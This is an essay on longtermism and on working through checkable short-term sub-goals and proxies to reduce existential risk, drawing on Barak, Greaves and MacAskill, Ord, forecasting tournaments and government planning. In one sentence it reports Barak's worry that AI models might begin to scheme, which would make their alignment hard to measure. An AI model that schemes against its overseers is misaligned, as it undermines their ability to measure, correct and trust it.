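# Short-term sub-goals as a way to serve long-term aims in AI safety and existential risk work

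## The argument for working through short-term sub-goals

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People who call for a long view of climate change or poverty usually mean decades, or perhaps a century, while longtermists ask how today's choices may matter thousands or even millions of years from now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) draw this contrast in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view.

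Much longtermist work concerns existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Existential Risk* as risks of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

It is hard to tell whether work to reduce such a risk has helped. A malaria charity can count deaths, but someone who wants the year 3000 to go better cannot wait to see the result. One response is to pursue a sub-goal, a nearer goal that should help people reach a more distant one. A milestone is a sub-goal with a measure and usually a date, so that anyone can check whether people reached it. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something important that nobody can measure directly. In protecting Earth from asteroids, for example, the distant aim is that no impact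 ever wipes out humanity, and finding the large asteroids is a sub-goal. Finding 90% of them by a stated year would be a milestone, and the share found so far is a proxy for how safe we are.

### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the bolder view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions we can often "simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with. They described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers".

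They reach this by assuming that the future is very large in expectation and that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives. A 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, already gives an expected 10¹⁵ future people, about 100,000 times the number alive today. Now compare two actions. Let ΔS be the average difference in value between them in each year of the near future, and ΔL the average difference in each year after that. If the near future lasts t years and the whole future T years, the total difference is

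t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL

A 1% chance of a billion years equals ten million years in expectation. If t is 100 years, the far-future term therefore dominates once ΔL exceeds roughly one hundred-thousandth of ΔS. Greaves and MacAskill consider that a very low threshold.

The calculation uses value as people can estimate it when they choose, so it doesn't require anyone to find out later whether the estimate of ΔL was accurate.

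Greaves and MacAskill (2021) later narrowed the thesis to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses, and set the start of the far future at around 100 years from now. For those decisions, they still hold that one can identify the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects alone. Elliott Thornley's summary of the revised paper includes one of its examples, in which spending $1.2 billion to detect every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would cut the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by an estimated 1 in 300 billion. With 10²⁴ expected future people, that works out to about 300,000 lives saved per $100, compared with about 0.025 for the best charities that focus on the near term.

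Astronomers can count asteroids, although no one will ever observe a change of 1 in 300 billion. So a person can accept the thesis and still spend their whole career on near-term, countable goals. The thesis is about which effects make an action good, and it leaves open how people should pursue them. Greaves and MacAskill even allow that handing out malaria bednets might be the best thing for the far future, though they think it unlikely.

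### Barak's essay

The clearest case for sub-goals comes from a critic of longtermism, Boaz Barak, in *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022). Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has since turned to AI alignment, objects only to longtermism as a philosophy. He doesn't object to the beliefs, which often accompany it, that existential risk is substantial within the next few decades and that AI is the largest source of it. He also thinks that society tends to be too short-sighted and prepares too little even for dangers that experts have predicted.

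Part of Barak's complaint is about precision. Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth more than a hundred billion times a billion lives. Barak replies that nobody can estimate probabilities anywhere near that finely. He suggests that if someone averaged the opinions of 1,000 experts, what one of them had for breakfast could shift the result by more than 0.001 percent. If one expert's estimate moves by one percentage point, the average does move by 0.001 points, which is a million billion times larger than the reduction Bostrom describes. For far-off risks, Barak would accept only rough verdicts such as "possible" or "can't be ruled out".

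From there he moves to feedback, under the heading "We cannot improve what we cannot measure". A probability is invisible until the event happens or fails to happen, so people who work to lower one cannot tell whether they are succeeding. Some risks do come with quantities to push on, such as carbon emissions or the number of nuclear warheads. For very unlikely and distant events, good proxies are hard to find, and he doubts that anybody can act on those risks directly until someone finds one. (Other critics, Chugg among them, make a related argument that a focus on the long term destroys the means by which people make progress.)

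A reader who commented on Barak's essay objected that we improve many things without measuring them, such as a marriage or the happiness of employees. This is a valid objection to the heading, but Barak's argument depends on feedback, which doesn't have to be numerical. People in a marriage get plenty of it, such as a complaint about a forgotten anniversary. Later in the essay, Barak himself recommends problems with solutions that people can verify, which is a less strict requirement than measurement.

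### Imperfect proxies

In Barak's view, an imperfect proxy is good enough if it prompts new ideas and brings gradual improvement. He takes his evidence from his own field. Theoretical computer scientists have long judged algorithms by worst-case asymptotic complexity, which is how fast the running time grows with input size on the hardest possible inputs. Real inputs are seldom the hardest ones, so this measure can misjudge how a program performs in practice, yet researchers made a great deal of progress by trying to reduce it. Similarly, engineers train a machine learning model by reducing a loss function, a number that summarises its errors on the training data, and the training can be useful even if the loss doesn't match the task they care about.

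Both examples come from fields where people can also check the outcome that the proxy stands for. A programmer can time an algorithm that is supposed to be fast, and users soon notice if a model with a low loss is useless. Researchers can therefore find out when a proxy has stopped being a good one. There is no equivalent check for extinction, so the examples show that imperfect proxies can work, but not that they will work for reducing extinction risk.

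*Against long term thinking*, an essay on Geoffrey Irving's website, gives a more detailed example of how a near target can serve a distant one. It describes a program its author wrote in high school to play kalah, a board game in which players move and capture stones. A game usually lasts 20 to 30 moves and ends with a windfall of stones for one side. When the program searched four or five moves ahead, it made small gains but lost to any human who had planned for the ending. Once it could search seven or eight moves ahead, it won every game by a wide margin and took the windfall as well, even though its search did not reach the end for most of the game.

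The author gives two reasons why planning only eight moves ahead worked. Points scored late in that window tend to go to whoever controls the board, so near-term points were a proxy for control, which decided the ending. The program also played only the first move of each plan and then searched again from the new position, so the window kept sliding forward. The author concludes that people should plan 10 to 100 years ahead rather than ten thousand, since whoever shapes strong AI in the next 100 years will largely determine who has control afterwards.

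The kalah story is also a warning, because five moves were too few. The author learned this by watching many games to the end. Nobody has watched even one civilisation through to its end, so the choice of a 100-year window rests on judgement about what will decide the long run.

### Two extinctions

Barak's strongest claim is that efforts against long-term risks can succeed only if people tie them to shorter-term advances with clear uses. He supports it with one real case and one hypothetical one.

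The real case is the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Most researchers, he writes, believe that modern humans out-competed them with better tools and better social organisation. If so, improving their own tools and social organisation might have saved the Neanderthals, and would also have improved their daily lives. In trying to live better day to day, they were then working on the right problem, though they may have been unable to solve it.

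The cause of Neanderthal extinction is less settled than this. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 researchers and found that the field regards demography as the principal cause. The more recent *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes the reasons as still unclear and lists four groups of hypotheses, which may overlap: demography, environment, competition and interbreeding. How well Barak's example holds depends on which hypotheses are right. Better tools and more food might have helped a population that was too small, but they would not obviously have stopped a slow genetic merger with incoming modern humans.

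Barak considers a hypothetical total nuclear war 50 years from now. He cannot rule out that, in hindsight, extending the Middle Ages forever and suppressing science by force would have produced more good overall. But he thinks no society could ever do it, because humanity will not halt its own progress to avoid a hypothetical danger. That leaves diplomacy, international cooperation and monitoring technology, with countries cutting their arsenals "one warhead at a time". He says this may or may not work, but it is the only approach we have. He considers the number of warheads a pretty good proxy for the chance of extinction, though the two may not be directly related.

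Barak is probably right that a permanent Middle Ages is impossible, but there are many options between that and counting warheads. Two governments can set up a direct telephone line for crises, or change who has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. These steps are small and practical, yet nobody can say how much they lower the odds of war. His example rules out the enormous sacrifice, but not modest work whose effects can't be measured.

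### The advice

Barak's summary is "think of the long term, but act and measure in the short term". He suggests that even people worried about long-term risk should spend most of their time on present problems whose solutions they can verify and might advance the long-term goal. These can be practical problems, but they can also be mathematical questions, computational challenges or predictions that an experiment could test. When Barak reposted the essay a year later on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, he added that he meant this advice mostly for technical people and less for policy makers. The distinction matters because a treaty negotiator has fewer checkable problems to choose from than a mathematician.

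He has applied the same rule to his later field. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he doubts that safety methods will work on future models if they show no signs of working on current ones. He admits that AI is a harder case than aviation, where engineers could track one outcome, whether the plane landed safely, and still took 50 years to cut the death rate per distance flown by a factor of about 100. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he expects progress on alignment to take many rounds of experiments, and he rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible, much as he had rejected the permanent Middle Ages. He also says the approach could fail if models begin to scheme, because people would then struggle to measure the models' alignment, let alone improve it.

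### The argument in steps

Put in order, and with "check" in place of "measure", the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can observe whether an action has changed the probability of a distant catastrophe or otherwise improved the distant future.
2. People make dependable progress on a problem only when they can check whether their attempts are working.
3. For at least some distant aims there are nearer goals that people can check, and reaching these makes success at the distant aim more likely.
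4. A proxy can guide this work even if it matches the distant aim imperfectly.
5. No society will avert a distant catastrophe through one huge sacrifice against a hypothetical danger. If it succeeds, it will do so through a series of steps that each show results.
6. Therefore, people who want to improve the distant future should work through checkable sub-goals.

Barak gives premise 3 the least support. He offers warheads and emissions as examples, but concedes that finding a proxy is difficult for very unlikely, far-off events. Where no proxy can be found, premises 1 and 2 still imply that direct work on that risk is guesswork. The conclusion is then to look for a proxy first or work on something else.

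The conclusion also comes in three strengths, and Barak moves between them in his essay. The mildest is that sub-goals are useful. It requires only premises 3 and 4, and hardly anyone would dispute it. A stronger version is that most effort should go to sub-goals, which Barak recommends when he tells worried readers to spend most of their time in the present. This requires premise 2 to hold as a general rule and the available sub-goals to be worth the time. The strongest is that nothing else can work, which Barak claims when he writes that reducing long-term risk "can only succeed through short-term progress". This requires premise 5, and it requires premise 2 to hold without exception. One clear case of people lowering a grave risk through work they could not check would refute the strongest version but not the two milder ones.

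Barak also argues that short-term sub-goals provide some insurance. If the long-term risk never becomes real, or the short-term problem turns out to have nothing to do with it, whoever solved the problem has still made measurable progress. This applies more to results that people value for other reasons, such as a theorem or a new vaccine, than to sub-goals that matter only as steps, such as a catalogue of asteroids that turn out to pose no threat. The insurance is also worth much less to a strong longtermist, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures the far-future benefits are so much larger that a present benefit could do little more than break a tie.

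Some longtermists accepted a good part of the argument anyway. One reader of Barak's LessWrong post expected many longtermists to agree with much of it, "including the practicality of focusing on short-term sub-goals", but rejected his treatment of the large numbers. Estimates of how many future lives are at stake vary by dozens of orders of magnitude, but this reader found even the lowest high enough to be compelling. The reader still wanted the immensity of the future to motivate people, and thought most longtermists would gladly leave a cause such as AI alignment if someone showed them a greater danger, such as an asteroid certain to hit the Earth in 100 years.

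## Why work on distant risks gets so little feedback

Barak starts from the premise that nobody can observe whether an action has changed the probability of a distant catastrophe. One way to test this is to take a published estimate of the risk, suppose that somebody halves the risk, and work out how long it would take to notice.

### How long it would take to notice

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 to "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), a data scientist objected that nobody can check such numbers. We can judge a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days they gave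 a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, so we can't judge forecasts of it this way.

A risk of 1 in 6 per century works out at roughly 1 in 600 a year. (Compounding gives 1 in 550, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Suppose a programme halves this to 1 in 1,200. Each year without a catastrophe is then slightly more likely than it would have been otherwise, so survival is weak evidence that the programme worked. After n years, the evidence favours "halved" over "unchanged" by a ratio of

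(1 − 1/1200)ⁿ / (1 − 1/600)ⁿ ≈ exp(n/1200)

After a century the ratio is only 1.09, so someone who started out 50% confident in the programme would be 52% confident. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of evidence, would take 1,200 × ln 20 years, or about 3,600 years.

Changing the assumptions doesn't help much. A programme that removed the risk entirely would still need 1,800 years to reach 20 to 1, and one that cut it by 1% would need 180,000. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes that range as surprisingly narrow. Detecting a halving would take nearly 900 years if the total risk were 1 in 2 per century, and more than 10,000 if it were 1 in 18.

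Even if the programme halves the risk, as its designers hoped, humanity has only about a 5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe during the 3,600 years it would take to prove that the programme works.

Extinction adds a further problem, because only survivors can look at the evidence, and they will see an unbroken record of survival whether or not the programme worked. If they should correct for this completely, the ratio stays at 1 forever and 3,600 years is too optimistic. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should correct for it. The problem matters less for a permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia, which Ord also counts as existential catastrophes, because people would still be around to notice.

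### Evidence about parts of a risk

The calculation is based only on survival, but for some risks there is other evidence. The scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to estimate the odds that an extinction-level asteroid will hit Earth in the next century, and got about 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate for asteroids is 1 in 1 million. Asteroids have perhaps the best historical record of any such risk, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of 300.

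Climate change is a better example of what people can learn within a lifetime. In a 2024 talk on how the risks had changed since his book, Ord split the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does. The worst of the standard emissions scenarios now looks clearly too pessimistic, and he gives some of the credit to deliberate action. Climate scientists had long thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. That range hardly changed in 40 years of research, but they have since narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Because the new range reflects better knowledge rather than a less sensitive climate, Ord distinguishes between lowering a risk and discovering that it was lower all along.

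Both updates came far sooner than 3,600 years because scientists could study parts of the risk separately. But a reader of the talk pointed out that estimates for the third part had got worse, since newer reports put serious damage at lower temperatures than older ones did. Ord agreed that this looked like a serious negative update, and said that "mixed" might summarize the climate risk better than his original "down". So even with good evidence on each part, it can be hard to tell whether the total risk has risen or fallen.

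Other risks have fewer parts that anyone can study. After Covid, the invasion of Ukraine and ChatGPT, Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but he didn't think any of his four estimates had moved very far. He had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten. One reader replied that his own estimate of the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war was more than 800,000 times lower than the figure he attributed to Ord. Another reader thought that such a low number implied far too much confidence. All three were looking at the same history, and a few more decades without a nuclear war would do almost nothing to settle the disagreement.

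### Checking the forecasters instead

When people can't observe a risk, perhaps they can still check the forecaster who estimates it. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggested testing a forecaster's probabilities on other events and hoping that any skill carries over. But few past long-range forecasts can be tested. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that they were often too vague to score, and that the data needed to score others may no longer exist.

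*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few exceptions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring how well political experts predict events, questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

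The team scored each forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The team also compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicts the average rate of change. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

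| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear proliferation: average-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

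The proliferation specialists did well even at 25 years. For the countries that did go nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), they had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the generalists. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, and everyone got much worse at those with time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, attributed the contrast to how regular the causes are. A country that wants a bomb needs certain materials, technology and motives, which an expert can check one by one, but borders move for too many unrelated reasons to do the same.

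This is real evidence that some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead, but it's weaker evidence about existential risk. The team chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The samples were also small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

The study's one question about a true catastrophe shows how little a good record can tell us. In 1997 the specialists gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the generalists would have scored better, though neither group's reasoning would have changed. For the next 100 years the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing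 who had the better record didn't help choose between them.

Tetlock and colleagues add that we'll never know whether the true risk of nuclear war in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there is a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. That outcome is less than four times as likely under the tiny risk, so observing it does little to show which is right.

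### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked forecasters directly about existential risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. Over four months, the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's mind.

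The organisers hoped that short-range questions would eventually show whose long-range views to trust. By mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions, and they published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individually they did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend.

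Both groups also made large errors in particular fields, overestimating progress in climate technology and underestimating it in AI. In 2024, machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the experts' median forecast was 600,000. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

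The experts predicted the speed of AI progress better, which lends some support to their greater worry about AI, but a person can expect fast progress and still think the result will be safe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their views on long-range risks, the correlations were all close to zero. With 38 questions over about three years, the comparison could easily have missed a modest correlation. Until more questions resolve in 2030, the tournament provides little reason to trust one side's long-range estimates over the other's.

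### Popper, Masrani and Chugg

Some critics, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, think the lack of feedback is a reason to reject longtermism altogether. Popper preferred piecemeal reform to designing an ideal society. He advised people to pick an urgent evil, such as disease or illiteracy, and fight it directly. He argued that people can agree about present evils more easily than about ideals because the victims can describe what is wrong. Reformers can then listen to them and look for remedies that don't create something worse.

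Vaden Masrani (2020) quotes these passages at length in an essay against strong longtermism. He notes that an engineer who programs a robot to cross a room can measure the probabilities, and the robot learns what its actions do by bumping into walls. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, supposed in the 2019 version of their paper that $1 billion might cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. With 10¹⁵ expected future people, a gift of $10,000 then does as much good as saving 100,000 lives, while the same money would save about three through a malaria charity. Both estimates use the same form of arithmetic, but only the malaria figure rests on collected data. Masrani adds that people can always adjust the AI figure until it is the larger one, so no observation could count against it.

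Ben Chugg, who discussed the subject with Masrani on their podcast, goes further and argues that focusing on the long term destroys the means of making progress. In his view, progress consists of solving problems and then correcting the mistakes in the solutions. Painkillers led to an opioid epidemic and cars led to car accidents, and nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day. If people ignore the next hundred years, he says, they lose the only reliable feedback on whether their ideas are any good. He expects the reply that longtermists could work on present problems for the sake of the future, and answers that attention is limited, so guessing about distant problems takes time away from present ones.

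Part of this is convincing, because a movement that ignored everything before the year 2120 would have no way to learn. But Greaves and MacAskill proposed ignoring near-term effects when ranking actions, and people can still watch those effects closely to see whether a project is working. Chugg's point about attention is a better objection, but it shows only that distant work has a downside, not that it deprives other fields of feedback. Malaria researchers, for example, still have their data when others study engineered pandemics.

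Popper's own advice also leaves room for some work on existential risk. He warned against sacrificing one generation for the happiness of later ones, but this is a moral objection that would hold even if feedback were plentiful. He also wrote that "our immediate duties are undoubtedly to the present generation and to the next". Preventing a pandemic in the next 30 years fits within those duties, and Popper named epidemics among the evils to fight. But a future pandemic has no victims yet who could tell a reformer what is going wrong.

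### Replies from longtermists

One reader replied to Chugg that we can check how people's predictions have fared on other questions. The reader conceded that such checks are nearly meaningless for extremely small probabilities, perhaps anything below 1 in 1,000. But the reader argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make decisions, based on vague intuitions that are even harder to prove wrong. Chugg answered that he would rather judge the arguments directly than rely on anyone's track record. He also thought that numbers for unknowable events create a false sense of security.

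Another reader agreed that explicit probabilities can make people overconfident, but argued that stating them can also encourage criticism. If one person puts the risk from AI at 10% and another at 0.1%, both can see that they disagree and ask why. That seems right, and it's an advantage over words like "serious" or "remote". The tournament has tried the first reader's suggestion, which is also reasonable, but so far the records haven't separated good long-range judgement from bad.

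*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts subjective probabilities and agrees that existential risk deserves attention, but it compares speculative long-term projects to trying to beat the stock market. An investor may think that buying Indian shares looks profitable, but most investors who act on such views would do better with a diversified fund. Similarly, a project can look excellent in its own calculation and still belong to a type that usually disappoints, such as bets on tiny probabilities with no clear feedback. The essay recommends well-supported work on existential risk and avoiding the highly speculative kind. This argument doesn't require rejecting longtermism's values, and it allows exceptions for projects that can be shown to get useful feedback.

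### What kind of feedback the argument needs

The objection that people improve their marriages without measuring them helps show what feedback is missing in work on extinction risk. A married couple find out quickly when something is wrong, get many chances to try again, and can often tell which of their actions caused the trouble. They also learn about the marriage itself rather than a proxy for it.

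Work on a distant risk has none of these features if the only result that counts is whether the catastrophe happens, but it can have the first three if people look at intermediate steps. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaning indoor air with filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, partly because they should work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. A school could install them and compare its flu cases with another school's within one winter. If they made no difference, the researchers would know and could change the design. The school could not show that the same equipment would help to stop an engineered pandemic, because that conclusion depends on further reasoning about how such a pathogen would spread. How far short-run results support conclusions about long-run risk is a separate problem.

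Barak's second premise, that people need to check whether their attempts are working, is plausible for the steps. The link between the steps and the catastrophe needs a different kind of check, and at least two kinds exist.

A smaller disaster can provide some feedback. Covid was not an existential risk, but it tested some of the defences we would need against one. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Public health institutions did worse than Ord had expected. This feedback was fast and detailed, but it came from a disaster that killed many people, and it helps only if somebody acts on it. Ord found spending on biodefence afterwards disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States.

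The other is criticism, which is what Chugg asked for when he said he would rather judge arguments directly. A critic can find a mistake in a plan before the plan fails. If this counts as error correction, as Popper would surely have said it does, then long-term plans can still get some of it. But judging by the tournament, criticism works slowly without new observations. The participants had four months and good incentives to argue each other out of their mistakes, and they finished about as far apart as they had started.

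## How sub-goals are derived from a distant goal and put in order

People who work on a distant risk can get feedback on intermediate steps, but first they have to decide what those steps are. The usual method is backward chaining, which means starting from the final goal and working back, asking at each step what has to happen before it. Governments already plan this way for subjects such as forests and flooding, so there is some experience to learn from.

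### From a vision to an action plan

*A practical guide to long-term planning*, which Sam Hilton published as weeatquince (2021), draws on his two years of advising officials on long-term decisions. He found that almost all long-term plans have the same shape. They start with a vision of what the institution wants, often without a date. A few high-level targets follow, perhaps 10 to 30 years away, then more detailed targets a few years ahead, and finally action plans that staff can start on now. In a well-run plan, somebody also checks progress and holds the planners to account.

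The vision matters because people need long-term goals to work towards. Civil servants told Hilton that they couldn't do long-term work because ministers had never set any. A vision also has to outlast the people who wrote it, so he recommends seeking broad agreement on it, across party lines where possible. Wales held a national conversation before settling on its long-term well-being goals.

British climate policy has all of these layers. The long-term target is net zero emissions by 2050. According to the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*, the law requires the government to set a limit on emissions for each five-year period, 12 years before the period begins. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends each limit, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no government has ever set one against its advice. Ministers then work out which policies will keep emissions under the limit.

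| Period | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | Met, 1% below the limit |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | Met, 14% below |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | Met, 15% below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | Final statement due by May 2029 |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | |
| 2038–42 | 535 | |

The last two limits also cover Britain's share of international flights and shipping, so the limits tighten more than they appear to. Parliament approved the final one in June 2026, before the government had published a plan for meeting it. This is the order Hilton describes, with the target set before the actions.

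The checking also works, at least in that people hear about problems early. On the day of the vote, the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* called delivery the priority. The committee's progress report found that the government was moving too slowly. The notice for the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) shows MPs preparing to question the Climate Change Committee's chief executive about this in September. Agreement on the vision looks less secure. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports that the new budget passed comfortably but that the Conservatives and Reform opposed it, so a change of government could put the later targets at risk.

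Carbon is an unusually easy case because the sub-goals and the final goal use the same unit, so adding up the tonnes shows how far the country still has to go. Forestry England, by contrast, aims for the nation's forests to be "superb", which includes being resilient and highly valued. Planners turn this aim into plans for individual forests, mostly covering ten years, and local staff make shorter plans to carry them out. Foresters can't calculate how far a ten-year planting plan moves a forest towards being superb, so they have to rely on what they know about trees. Work on existential risk looks more like forestry than carbon in this respect, and it has much less experience to draw on.

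### Why targets stop at about 30 years

Hilton noticed that institutions rarely set targets more than about 30 years ahead. He cites the book *The Good Ancestor*, which says that businesses and governments with longer plans are very hard to find. The limit is loose, since Britain's 2050 target was 42 years away when Parliament first set it in 2008. People use longer forecasts, such as climate projections to 2100, to decide what to worry about, but they don't set targets for those dates.

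Hilton thinks the future is so uncertain that, in most cases, the best we can do is to be in a good position in about 30 years to face whatever comes next. Some longtermists had objected that they think in millions or billions of years. Hilton answers that a billion-year plan would be practically indistinguishable from a thousand-year plan, because we can reasonably influence only the next tens or hundreds of years.

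This last point is convincing, but common practice is weak evidence of the right horizon. Hilton himself reports that British ministers expect to stay in power for 1.5 to 2 years, that the Treasury estimates the effects of a policy over five years, and that national risk planning looks only two years ahead. That doesn't make two years the right horizon for thinking about risk. Forestry is better evidence, because foresters have good reasons to care about the distant future. They plant oaks that will grow for hundreds of years but still write their planting plans in ten-year cycles. However, a forester who plants the wrong trees can usually replant, while humanity can't recover from an existential catastrophe.

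Jack Malde, who commented on a draft of the guide, doubted that people's influence is limited to the next few decades. He thought that saving money for later generations or trying to improve society's values might affect events much further away. Hilton agreed that people can influence such events, but thought they would usually do so through targets a decade or so apart.

### Plans that people expect to change

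The main exception to the 30-year pattern is what Hilton calls adaptive planning, in which planners decide in advance what they will monitor and what would make them change course. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) applies this approach to tidal flooding in London for the rest of the century. It describes a set of possible "pathways" and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change, so planners did not have to decide in 2012, when the first plan came out, exactly which defences London would have in 2100.

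According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the Thames Estuary every five years and update the plan every ten. They look at the condition of the flood defences, the number of people and homes, and how fast the sea is rising. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding what will replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040, and kept every option open until then.

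The new schedule allows 30 years between that decision and a working replacement in 2070. But in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes cites a Financial Times report that senior agency officials now think London could need the replacement between 2050 and 2060. The barrier has closed more often and is wearing out faster than expected. If the officials are right, a decision in 2040 would leave 10 to 20 years to build the replacement.

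An adaptive plan works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. London has had decades of warning because the sea rises slowly and people can measure it every year. People who worry about an engineered pandemic can't count on nearly as much time, so they would have to make more of their preparations before any warning.

### Choosing a cause and planning within it

Hilton's methods help people better plan work in an area they have already chosen. Toby Ord replied to Hilton that longtermists mostly use their concern for the long term at an earlier step, to choose what to work on, such as existential risk, and then perhaps a particular risk within it. Ord thought that most of the benefit of longtermism comes from this choice, because the best areas may be far more important than a typical one.

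His example is nuclear disarmament. A person could choose to work on it for longtermist reasons and then spend their time on a short-term goal, such as restoring the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that lapsed under President Trump. This requires no long-term plan, although trying to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of the century would.

Hilton mostly agreed, but thought that planners' tools could also help people choose causes. He had to decide whether to talk to politicians about AI, pandemics or better institutions. He would have liked estimates of each risk over the next 5 to 25 years, but most published estimates cover a century.

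Ord is right that people can choose a cause without making a long-term plan. But restoring a missile treaty, his example, is only one of many things a person could do about nuclear weapons, and they would need some reason to think it's a good one. Malde raised the same issue about AI, asking what the 30-year vision and the intermediate targets would be if the danger is AI that doesn't share human aims. He said he would like to see somebody apply the method before he accepted it as useful, and Hilton agreed completely.

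### Intermediate goals for AI

People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI develops, have their own names for the layers. A theory of victory is a high-level account of how humanity could get through the arrival of very capable AI with lasting good results. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project, which is called an intervention. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an intermediate goal, and funding a particular trial an intervention.

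A chain of sub-goals for AI might start from the theory that governments will recognise dangerous systems in time and restrain them. One of Hilton's intermediate goals would fit under this theory, namely that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when it matters. He derived specific policies from that goal, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

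It is hard to know whether such a goal is a good one. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, wrote in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. He found very little consensus on which of them would even do more good than harm. People also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and that disagreement affects many others. Two people who give opposite answers will disagree about whether a policy that slows AI down by a year is progress, even if they agree on exactly what the policy will do.

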